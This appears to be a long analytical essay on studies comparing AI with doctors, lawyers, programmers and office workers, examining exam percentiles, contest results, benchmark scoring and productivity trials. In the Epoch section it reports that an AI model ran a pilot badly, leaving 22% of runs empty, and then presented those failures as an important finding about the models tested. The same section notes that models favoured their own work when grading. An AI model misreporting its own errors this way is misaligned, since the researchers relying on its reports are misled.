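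The published cases have a similar problem, because their grading scale had no deduction for excessive testing. Graders judged 87.5% of o1-preview's test plans correct and 1.5% unhelpful. For one patient, who turned out to have Crohn's disease, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and still got one point out of two. Peter Brodeur himself warned, in comments reported by Fortune (2026), that AI tends to suggest unnecessary testing that could do more harm than good.

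The marking scheme can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4 scored 42% on the same management questions under the same scheme, and the newer model scored about twice that (86% in the preprint, 89% in the journal version). The newer model may reason better, write longer answers, or both. Limiting every answer to the same length before marking would help to separate these explanations. The doctors had answered the same cases, and only the time and the marking differed, so allenlimd's further objection that the cases were different is mistaken.

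### Microsoft's simulated consultations

In all these experiments, somebody else had already gathered the information. In *SDBench*, a test built by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, the doctor or AI system has to ask for it. The test-taker starts with a short summary without the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to an answer. If the case record lacks a requested result, the AI system that answers the requests makes up a realistic one. An AI judge scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 counts as correct. The researchers also estimate the cost of every test ordered, so listing 30 tests adds to the estimated cost, unlike in the management cases.

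The doctors' scores against Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, depended heavily on what they were allowed to use. In the 2025 version of the study, the 21 American and British generalists solved about a fifth of the journal cases. They worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. For the version in *Science*, a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives scores of 22% for doctors without references and 36% for those who could use textbooks and internet searches.

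Doctors with references therefore scored about 14 points higher than doctors without them. They still scored 47 points below the system, so the lack of references explains only a small part of its lead. The absence of specialists could explain more. 박 cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that in a real hospital specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult. Microsoft compared its system only with internists and general practitioners, so the study doesn't show how well a specialist who could consult colleagues and references would have done.

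박 reports Microsoft's claim that the system avoided unnecessary tests and so cut the estimated cost of diagnosis to between a third and a half of what it is with existing systems. These are estimates for tests that nobody performed. A real hospital might save less, for instance if its doctors repeated the tests before trusting the answer.

Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the accuracy of Microsoft's system depends heavily on the underlying language model, and that the system's gains are limited in emergency cases. Nori and colleagues report combined results for their validation and test cases. Developers often use validation cases to choose between versions of a system, and if Microsoft did so, the combined score is probably a little too high.

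EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft has arranged a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess, where it plans to compare the system's recommendations for real patients with those of doctors.

### How far the studies agree

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight recent comparisons in a table, including the ones by Goh and colleagues and by Brodeur and colleagues. Another is the 2025 management trial, also by Goh and colleagues, from which Brodeur and colleagues took their management cases. Four of the others used Google models. McDuff and colleagues tested theirs on published cases, while Tu, Saab and Liévin, each with colleagues, had actors play patients. Ferber and colleagues used OpenAI models on stored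 hospital records.

| Study | Cases | Doctors | Model | AI alone against doctors alone | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 5 vignettes | 92 | GPT-4 | Management score: 43.7% against 35.7% | Clinicians had already selected and ordered the information |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 302 published cases | 20 | PaLM 2, fine-tuned | Right diagnosis in the first ten: 59.1% against 44.4% | Edited cases with enough clues to solve them |
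| Tu and colleagues, 2025 | 159 acted scenarios | 20 | PaLM 2, fine-tuned | First diagnosis right: 78% against 66% | Doctors had to use an unfamiliar text chat |
| Saab and colleagues, 2026 | Acted consultations with images and documents | 19 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Right diagnosis in the first three: 80% against 68% | Text chat, no physical examination |
| Liévin and colleagues, 2026 | 100 acted scenarios over several visits | 21 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned | Appropriate plan at first visit: 95% against 72% | Unfamiliar text chat, no patient charts to review |
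| Ferber and colleagues, 2026 | 311 hospital records | 10 | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Right diagnosis: 87.8% against 78.1% | Only eight diagnoses; software generated the patients' replies |

The AI is ahead in all six, by 8 to 23 points. In the three studies with actors, doctors had to type to their patients, as a chatbot always does. Most doctors don't work that way, which may explain some of the AI's lead. In four of the six, the lead is smaller than the 14-point gap between Microsoft's doctors with references and those without. Changing what doctors are allowed to look up could therefore matter as much as choosing between a doctor and an AI, at least on cases as hard as Microsoft's.

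Brodeur and colleagues can still make a good case for their conclusion. The model they tested did at least as well as doctors on nearly every task, under several scoring systems, and other teams got similar results with other models. In the emergency experiment, the graders were blinded and the hospital's messy records were unedited, so the AI's lead doesn't seem to depend on clinicians having tidied up the cases first. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, one of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, called the evaluation methods "exemplary".

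They also checked whether o1-preview might have memorised the published cases. It included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before the end of its training data and 73.5% of later ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.59). This is only partly reassuring, because the percentages imply just 34 later cases. Using the standard 95% confidence interval, the true drop could be as large as 23 points.

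Apart from the acted consultations and the eleven vignettes, nearly all of this evidence comes from two hospitals in Boston, so the studies are less independent than their number suggests. Brodeur and colleagues, McDuff and colleagues and Microsoft all used the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series of case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Microsoft's emergency records and those of Ferber and colleagues come from MIMIC, a database built at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that also supplied the 76 emergency patients. Faisal, who leads a competing European project, said that success on Boston vignettes "tells you little about a 78-year-old in a London emergency department".

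In April 2026, the month of the *Science* paper, the hospital group Mass General Brigham publicised a study by Rao and colleagues in which language models failed at listing possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. By contrast, the model tested by Brodeur and colleagues succeeded on 78.3% of hard published cases. The scoring may explain much of the difference, since they gave credit to any list that contained the right diagnosis, even if it left out other diseases that a careful doctor would want to exclude.

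### Headlines and the researchers' own caveats

Microsoft titled its October 2026 announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The Indian news site ummid.com ran the headline *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate than doctors* (2026). The "up to" is important, because that ratio is roughly right only for the doctors without references. On the emergency records, the system was 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors. A Fox News story on the website of WFMD, a Maryland radio station, has a more accurate headline, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

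The emergency experiment produced headlines such as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). The patients and their records were real, but the model had no part in anyone's care. Slashdot's *In Real-World Test, an AI Model Did Better Than ER Doctors* (2026) also misidentifies the two doctors, who were internists. An emergency specialist might have done better at triage, or at least differently.

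The press release overstated the result, as journalists did. Its first sentence said the AI outperformed doctors "in emergency room decisions", but the task was to write a second opinion from a file. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that the sentence was "too optimistic". Brodeur and colleagues had themselves called the experiment a proof of concept, noting that emergency staff mostly have to decide on urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient. They also asked for prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of their care.

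Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors and one of its two blind graders, discussed the results in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. He said they showed that the models' diagnostic performance was not just an artefact of vignettes, but that deploying the models would not necessarily make a difference to patients. He did not think the technology could replace doctors, though others have since argued in *JAMA* for autonomous AI care. He wanted to use it as a warning system that detects when a doctor may be going in the wrong direction. Such a system would help only if doctors took the right warnings seriously and ignored the wrong ones. Researchers can only test this with practising clinicians, as in a recent trial in Kenyan clinics.

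## Examinations, contests and graded samples of work

Claims that AI has overtaken lawyers, programmers or office workers often rest on comparisons as small as the medical ones. Some of these comparisons use exams, where a percentile depends on who else took the test. Others use contests, which may consist of a single problem, or samples of work that experts have graded.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

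According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers. That score was at about the 90th percentile. The older GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th.

Half of the points on this exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from eight written tasks. GPT-4 got 158 points on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

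A percentile is the share of some group that scored lower. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles for the total score, and OpenAI cited no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's figure roughly matched a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. He then worked out where GPT-4's score would fall in other groups.

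| Comparison group | Total (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written tasks (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The biggest drop comes from replacing February candidates with July ones. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In the Illinois data, the median candidate scored about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 was 34 points above the February median and 16 points above the July median.

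The July group still includes people repeating the exam, about 23% of candidates nationally. Nobody publishes the distribution of scores for first-time candidates, so Martínez estimated it. He assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6 and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 was therefore (298 − 287.6)/35 = 0.30 standard deviations above the mean, or at about the 62nd percentile.

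The last row leaves out everyone who failed. The most common pass mark is 270, and about 31% of first-time candidates score below it. Of every 100 first-timers, then, 62 did worse than GPT-4, but 31 of those failed. That leaves 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48th, which is the figure in its tables for a score of 300.)

The February figure is hard to defend as a general description, because it compares GPT-4 mostly with people who had failed before. The people who passed are the closest match for a claim about AI and lawyers, though they were not yet lawyers. The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Either way, GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, which Martínez puts at about the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates.

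He has more serious doubts about the written score. The graders were lawyers, but they had no training in marking this exam and no official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. The multiple-choice result held up much better. GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right over 50 new runs, compared with 75.7% originally.

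The claim that GPT-4 passed is far safer than the claim about the top 10%. With 158 points from the multiple-choice half, it needed only 112 from the written half to reach 270, and about 96% of first-time candidates score higher than that. GPT-4 would have failed only if the graders had been more than 28 points too generous. But passing shows only that a model can answer the exam's questions. Martínez points out that these cover general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that a lawyer's job isn't answering multiple-choice questions.

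### Twenty lawyers and five agreements

Reviewing a contract is closer to what lawyers do. In February 2018, the legal technology company LawGeex announced that its software had beaten 20 experienced American lawyers at spotting risks in five non-disclosure agreements. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018), reports an average accuracy of 94% for the software and 85% for the lawyers. The scoring penalised both missed risks and false alarms, according to the Law Gazette, and the lawyers took 92 minutes on average while the software took 26 seconds.

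LawGeex was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution, but it took some precautions. Law professors took part in the study, and a consultant acting as referee chose the agreements. According to the report's description, quoted by Best Practice AI, they came from a public collection of documents from the energy company Enron, and the longest was five pages. The five agreements totalled 18 pages.

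The human sample is better than those in many of the medical studies. Twenty lawyers are enough for a fairly precise average on these agreements, and their scores ranged from 67% to 94%. The study's weakness is that it used only five agreements, all of the same type. Adding more lawyers would not have shown how the software did on a lease, a merger contract, or even a longer non-disclosure agreement. A company that pays lawyers to check large numbers of short, standard agreements could reasonably have decided to try the software based on this result. The result was very weak evidence about contract law in general, and no evidence about advising a client or negotiating.

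Later accounts made the result sound more general. The World Economic Forum's *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* (2018) reports, below that headline, that the best lawyer also scored 94%, so the software did not outperform all 20. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* says the best lawyers did better than the software. The Law Society of Ireland's *Bots beat briefs in spotting contract loopholes* (November 2019), citing a newspaper magazine, repeats the 94% and 85% scores but describes a contest against "five experienced US lawyers", probably because somebody confused the number of lawyers with the number of agreements.

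General-purpose models have since taken on work that once needed specialised software. In 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai tested 13 AI tools on 30 contract-drafting tasks. According to LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer managed 70%, and the best AI tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, managed 73.3%. That is 21 reliable drafts for the lawyer and 22 for Gemini, a difference of one contract. Gemini's score was also the highest of 13, and the top score among many similar competitors usually includes some luck. It is fair to conclude that several AI tools could draft these contracts about as reliably as the lawyers. Google has since released much newer models.

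### What one contest can show

Contests avoid some of the problems of exams and vendor tests. The organisers write new problems, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The human contestants are often the best in the world, and they are trying hard to win.

In July 2025, OpenAI entered a model in the "heuristic" division of the finals run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. Contestants in this division write a program that scores as high as possible on an open-ended task. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists one problem, a ten-hour limit and OpenAI as a sponsor. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, came first and OpenAI's model second. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts his winning margin at about 9.5% and answers the question in its title with "Yes!"

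That answer was correct for one man, one model and one problem. A model that would beat Psyho in 19 out of 20 such contests would still have had a 5% chance of losing this one. So by the usual 95% standard, a single loss rules out only a winning chance above 95%. The model could have been much better than Psyho, about as good or much worse. The 9.5% margin adds some information, but it's hard to tell whether it is large without other contests to compare it with.

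The same contest gave better evidence about the model's general level. The model finished ahead of 11 of the 12 human finalists, which would be very unlikely for a mediocre contestant. AtCoder tested each final program on many inputs, which makes the scores more reliable, but all the inputs were for the same problem, and a different problem might have suited the model less.

Another AI system's results show how much a ranking can change between contests. In *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, the Japanese company Sakana AI reports that its ALE-Agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in a regular AtCoder contest in May 2025. Sakana AI says the agent came first in a later contest, ahead of 804 people. The agent may have improved in between, or the later problem may have suited it, but two results aren't enough to tell which.

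The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has six problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of them, for 35 of the 42 available points. That was the minimum score for a gold medal, which roughly a tenth of the students also won. If the six problems were a random sample of olympiad problems, the Wilson interval for the models' true success rate would run from 44% to 97%. The result showed that models could write complete proofs for some very hard problems, but it left their success rate on the next olympiad very uncertain. AI models have since moved well beyond olympiad problems in mathematics.

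Psyho's victory also went out of date quickly. The heuristic contest at the 2026 AtCoder finals ran over two days, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists an extra prize of 600,000 yen for anyone who came first and beat the AI. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans, but OpenAI still won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

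OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where contestants find exact solutions to mathematical problems. Its system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300. An OpenAI researcher said during the contest that the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

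In August 2026 a system from a different developer outscored the top student at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600 and the student 498.27. The system worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. Its 37-point lead is less than half the value of one problem and would not be very convincing by itself. Together with the two AtCoder wins, though, it makes a strong case that the best AI systems now beat the best people at competitive programming.

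These wins don't show how well AI does software engineering. A contest problem comes with a complete description and an automatic score, whereas programmers often have to find out what a customer wants and then maintain what they have built. The scores also don't show how much computing power the AI used. OpenAI's 2026 entry included software for using more of it during the contest.

### Better than a professional's work, or good enough to use

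OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure AI on ordinary professional work. The tasks came from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who worked in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and either chose the better one or called it a tie.

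The figure usually reported is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied. In the original study, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6%. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

Counting ties this way favours the model. If a model and a professional were equally good and a fifth of comparisons ended in a tie, each would win 40% and have a "wins or ties" score of 60%. In general, equally good work gives a score of (1 + t)/2, where t is the share of ties, so a score of 50% means parity only if there are no ties. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was below parity no matter how many ties it had. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless more than about 42% were ties.

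Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 of the tasks. A score near 50% on these has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to follow progress over several generations of models. But there are only five tasks per occupation, which is enough to learn very little about whether AI can do a particular job. If a model won or tied four out of five accounting tasks, the interval for accounting would run from 38% to 96%.

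Researchers also disagree about which occupations to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. They have a rival product to promote, but their objection is reasonable if the aim is to track the best models. GDPval's broader selection seems better for studying how AI might affect office work generally. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in Kan and colleagues' November 2026 results, yet they describe it as bad at software engineering. This is another reason not to rely on a single average.

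Beating a professional doesn't make a model's work usable. A grader can prefer the model's report even when both reports contain a serious error. A model can also lose every comparison to an excellent professional while producing work that any client would accept. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in February 2026 that progress on benchmarks of this kind would correlate with economic usefulness, but that the tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation.

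### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch tried a different test in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results against a rubric, a list of the things it would expect from an employee's work, rather than comparing them with one person's attempt. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

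Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, but that 65% is easy to misread as the share of tasks the models completed. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. Some failures also matter much more than others. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

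The choice of tasks made complete failure more likely, though. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to track what AI still can't do, but the finding that AI failed every task therefore leaves out one it could usually do.

In November, Epoch published a second round with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The October round showed a mismatch in the same direction, with GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but level with it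 on Epoch's work tasks.

Some of this mismatch could be chance. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way. Fable 5.2 was probably the better model for Epoch's work, but its lead is uncertain in size and might disappear at a company that does different work. Still, anyone choosing between the two for a particular job would do better to try both on that job than to rely on the index.

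The verdict also depends on who sets the standard. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor, but not the level it expects of an employee. Another employer might judge the same work more strictly or more leniently.

Hong's results are also a reason to be careful with automated grading. Epoch graded the work by hand, and the models preferred their own output to better human work when they judged it themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues offer an automated grading service alongside GDPval because expert graders are expensive. If an AI grader has the same preference, it will give models a higher win rate than human experts would.

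Work that falls short of Epoch's standard may still be useful to an employee who can correct it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that someone has to check the work and fix each mistake. A rubric score doesn't show whether that takes less time than doing the task from scratch.

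## Trials of people working with and without AI

To find out whether AI saves people time, researchers have to time them working with it and without it. Two well-known programming trials did this and got opposite results. In one, an AI tool cut the time for a task by more than half. In the other, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI.

The first trial tested GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 suggested code as a programmer typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone was asked to write the same toy web server as quickly as possible. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it.

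The Copilot group took 55.8% less time on average, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. That makes them 2.3 times as fast, though people usually quote the result as "55.8% faster". At the two ends of the interval, they would be 1.3 times or nine times as fast. The trial leaves little doubt that Copilot helped with this task, but its estimate of how much is very imprecise. The averages also leave out the 25 people who didn't finish, 10 with Copilot and 15 without. If most of them were struggling, the true benefit was probably larger.

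*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the second trial, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do on those projects, and METR randomly determined whether they could use AI for each task.

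| | Copilot trial | METR's first trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95 freelancers, 70 of whom finished | 16 developers with an average of five years on their project |
| Work | One toy web server, the same for everyone | 246 real tasks of about two hours each |
| Existing code | A short template | 1.1 million lines on average |
| AI | Copilot's 2022 autocomplete | Mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
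| Pay | $20 to $160, more for finishing sooner | $150 an hour |
| End of the task | The code passed 12 tests that participants could see | The developer had made any changes a reviewer asked for |
| Chance decided | Who got Copilot | Which tasks allowed AI |
| Change in time | −55.8% (−89% to −21%) | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

### Randomising people or tasks

The Copilot trial randomised people, so it compared one group of programmers with another. Some programmers are much faster than others, and four people without Copilot took more than 300 minutes. With only 35 finishers in each group, differences like these make the confidence interval wide, but dropping the four slowest people didn't change the conclusion.

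METR randomised tasks. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so a fast programmer lowered the average time on both sides. This takes far fewer people, but the tasks themselves varied from minutes to hours. Before the draw, developers had forecast how long each task would take without AI, and METR used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty. It fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

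where AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The estimate of β is about 0.17, and e^0.17 is about 1.19, which gives the 19%. Without the adjustment, tasks with AI took 34% longer, partly because chance had assigned AI to slightly harder ones. The adjustment is fair, since nobody knew which tasks would allow AI when they made the forecasts, but it shrinks the headline number by almost half.

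The Copilot trial used only one task, so its interval can't reflect variation between tasks. METR's trial had many tasks but only 16 people, and when Becker and colleagues resampled the developers as well as their tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The original interval's lower end was only 2%, so a wider one could easily include zero. The trial is therefore better evidence of a slowdown among these 16 people than among experienced programmers in general.

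### Why both results can be right

The intervals are so far apart that chance is an unlikely explanation. Weaker AI can't explain the slowdown either, since METR's developers had much better models than the freelancers did.

The more likely reason is that the tasks were different. A toy web server is short, comes with complete instructions, and resembles a lot of code that models have learned from. METR's developers were changing huge programs that they already knew well, and much of what they knew wasn't written down where the AI could find it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew more about. Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

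The result of a randomised trial at Google fell between the two. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports that developers with AI were about 21% faster, again on a task the researchers had set.

METR's developers might not have been skilled at using AI, since only 44% of them had used Cursor before, though METR trained them. The paper originally reported a speedup of about 25% for the one developer known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had had over 100 hours before the trial, and adding his tasks reduced the group's speedup to roughly zero. METR had warned that it had too little data for firm conclusions about subgroups.

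METR measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI. The developers could always ignore it, and did in about one in six of the recordings METR checked. A slowdown therefore means they often used AI when it made them slower. Speed may not have been their only reason for using it, since some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

### What the programmers believed

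Before starting, the developers in METR's trial predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and outside experts predicted a larger cut. Afterwards, the developers thought it had cut their time by 20%. The gap between that 20% reduction and the measured 19% increase is 39 percentage points, which *IACDM* (2026), a proposal for organising AI-assisted programming, calls its "central empirical motivation". Given the trial's confidence interval, the gap could be from 22 to 59 points.

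Programmers sometimes underrate AI. Participants in the Copilot trial estimated a gain of 35%, well below the measured one. Those who had used Copilot gave the same average estimate as those who had only watched a one-minute video about it.

Nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without it, which helps explain both errors. METR's developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They were wrong about the difference AI would make, which they could not observe directly.

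This is a reason to be careful with surveys. In one published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

### METR's second trial

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer AI tools. Its 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and advised readers not to rely on them.

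Tasks that allowed AI took the 10 returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the 47 new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speedup.

There is better evidence that something changed for the returning developers. The ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell by 31% between the 2025 and 2026 trials, with an interval of about 5% to 50% if the two estimates are treated as independent. But this calculation compares the original 16 developers with the 10 who returned, and those 10 may not have been typical of the original group.

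The new developers' estimated gain was smaller, which is a little surprising because their projects included smaller and newer ones, where one would expect AI to help more. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

METR's main objection to its own figures is that AI had become too popular for the experiment to work as intended. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. If these developers gained the most from AI, the trial understates the average gain. They may not have, since developers in METR's first trial who expected AI to save them time were slower with it.

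Those who did take part could also keep tasks out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. This too makes AI look less useful. Suppose AI halves the time for 30 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 70. AI then saves 15% of the developer's time. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30, the trial will show a saving of only about 6%.

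METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. This probably worsened both kinds of selection and biased the estimate further in the same direction.

The bias from running several AI agents (programs that carry out a task with little supervision) at once is harder to predict. Developers often did unrelated work while they waited for an agent to finish. AI would look slower than it was if they counted all the waiting time, and faster if they left out the minutes spent checking on the agent. METR (2026) says only that these times are unreliable.

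Two smaller problems could also distort the results. Developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they tended to give up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI is too short and the measured gain too small. Some also said they now chose tasks that suited AI. That could make AI look more valuable than it is, because saving hours on a task is worth little to someone who wouldn't otherwise have done it.

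METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. These conclusions seem right, because most of the biases it describes would make the benefit of AI look smaller.

Randomising people would prevent developers from withholding tasks, but anyone assigned to work without AI would have to give it up completely, so more developers would refuse to take part. METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks like the one in the Copilot trial. These changes might reduce the problem, but they would also make the trials less like ordinary work, and the strength of METR's first trial was that it studied ordinary work.

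### How people kept quoting the 19%

The first result spread quickly. Within days, the Language Log post *The effect of AI tools on coding* (July 2025) noted that the newer Claude 4 might give a different result. Many later accounts left out such warnings. In January 2026, Rogelberg's *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (2026) called the trial a "recent study", though *Fortune* had first published the article the previous July. The article warned that the sample was small, but it described the AI tools as "brand new" to the developers, although 93% had used language models before.

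METR's February update spread more slowly than the original trial. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* says the original was "all over the place", but its author didn't see the update until some time after it appeared. In July 2026 the Chinese portal Sina ran an item headlined *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%*, or "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". That figure isn't quite right even for the original trial, because a developer whose tasks take 19% longer completes about 16% less in an hour.

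Researchers also kept citing the old figure. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets developers do, repeated it in October. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), from the same month, cited it more carefully. It said that the tools then available had slowed experienced developers in familiar repositories, which will remain true however much AI improves.

Some people who did read the update misunderstood it. The update reported a "speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18% less time with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, states that the estimate for the original developers was "essentially unchanged" and plots an 18% slowdown next to the earlier 19% one. The minus sign was probably misread as a slowdown. Others made the opposite mistake of claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, according to the blog post *METR’s developer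 productivity research* (2026).

The Copilot result had a similar history. *Vibe Coding* calls its 55% the most repeated productivity number in all the work it reviewed.

### Two larger studies without random assignment

Researchers can avoid METR's recruitment problem by observing people who are already using AI. Two large studies from 2026 did this.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months.

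Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But other things changed at the company during those months, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's pull requests after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% increase.

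He and colleagues' preferred estimate is 1.46 times as many pull requests at the level of AI use in April 2026. Averaged over the time since adoption, the gain is 42% by their simplest method. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted AI, give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the gain because they attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. They may be right, but even with 802 developers, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

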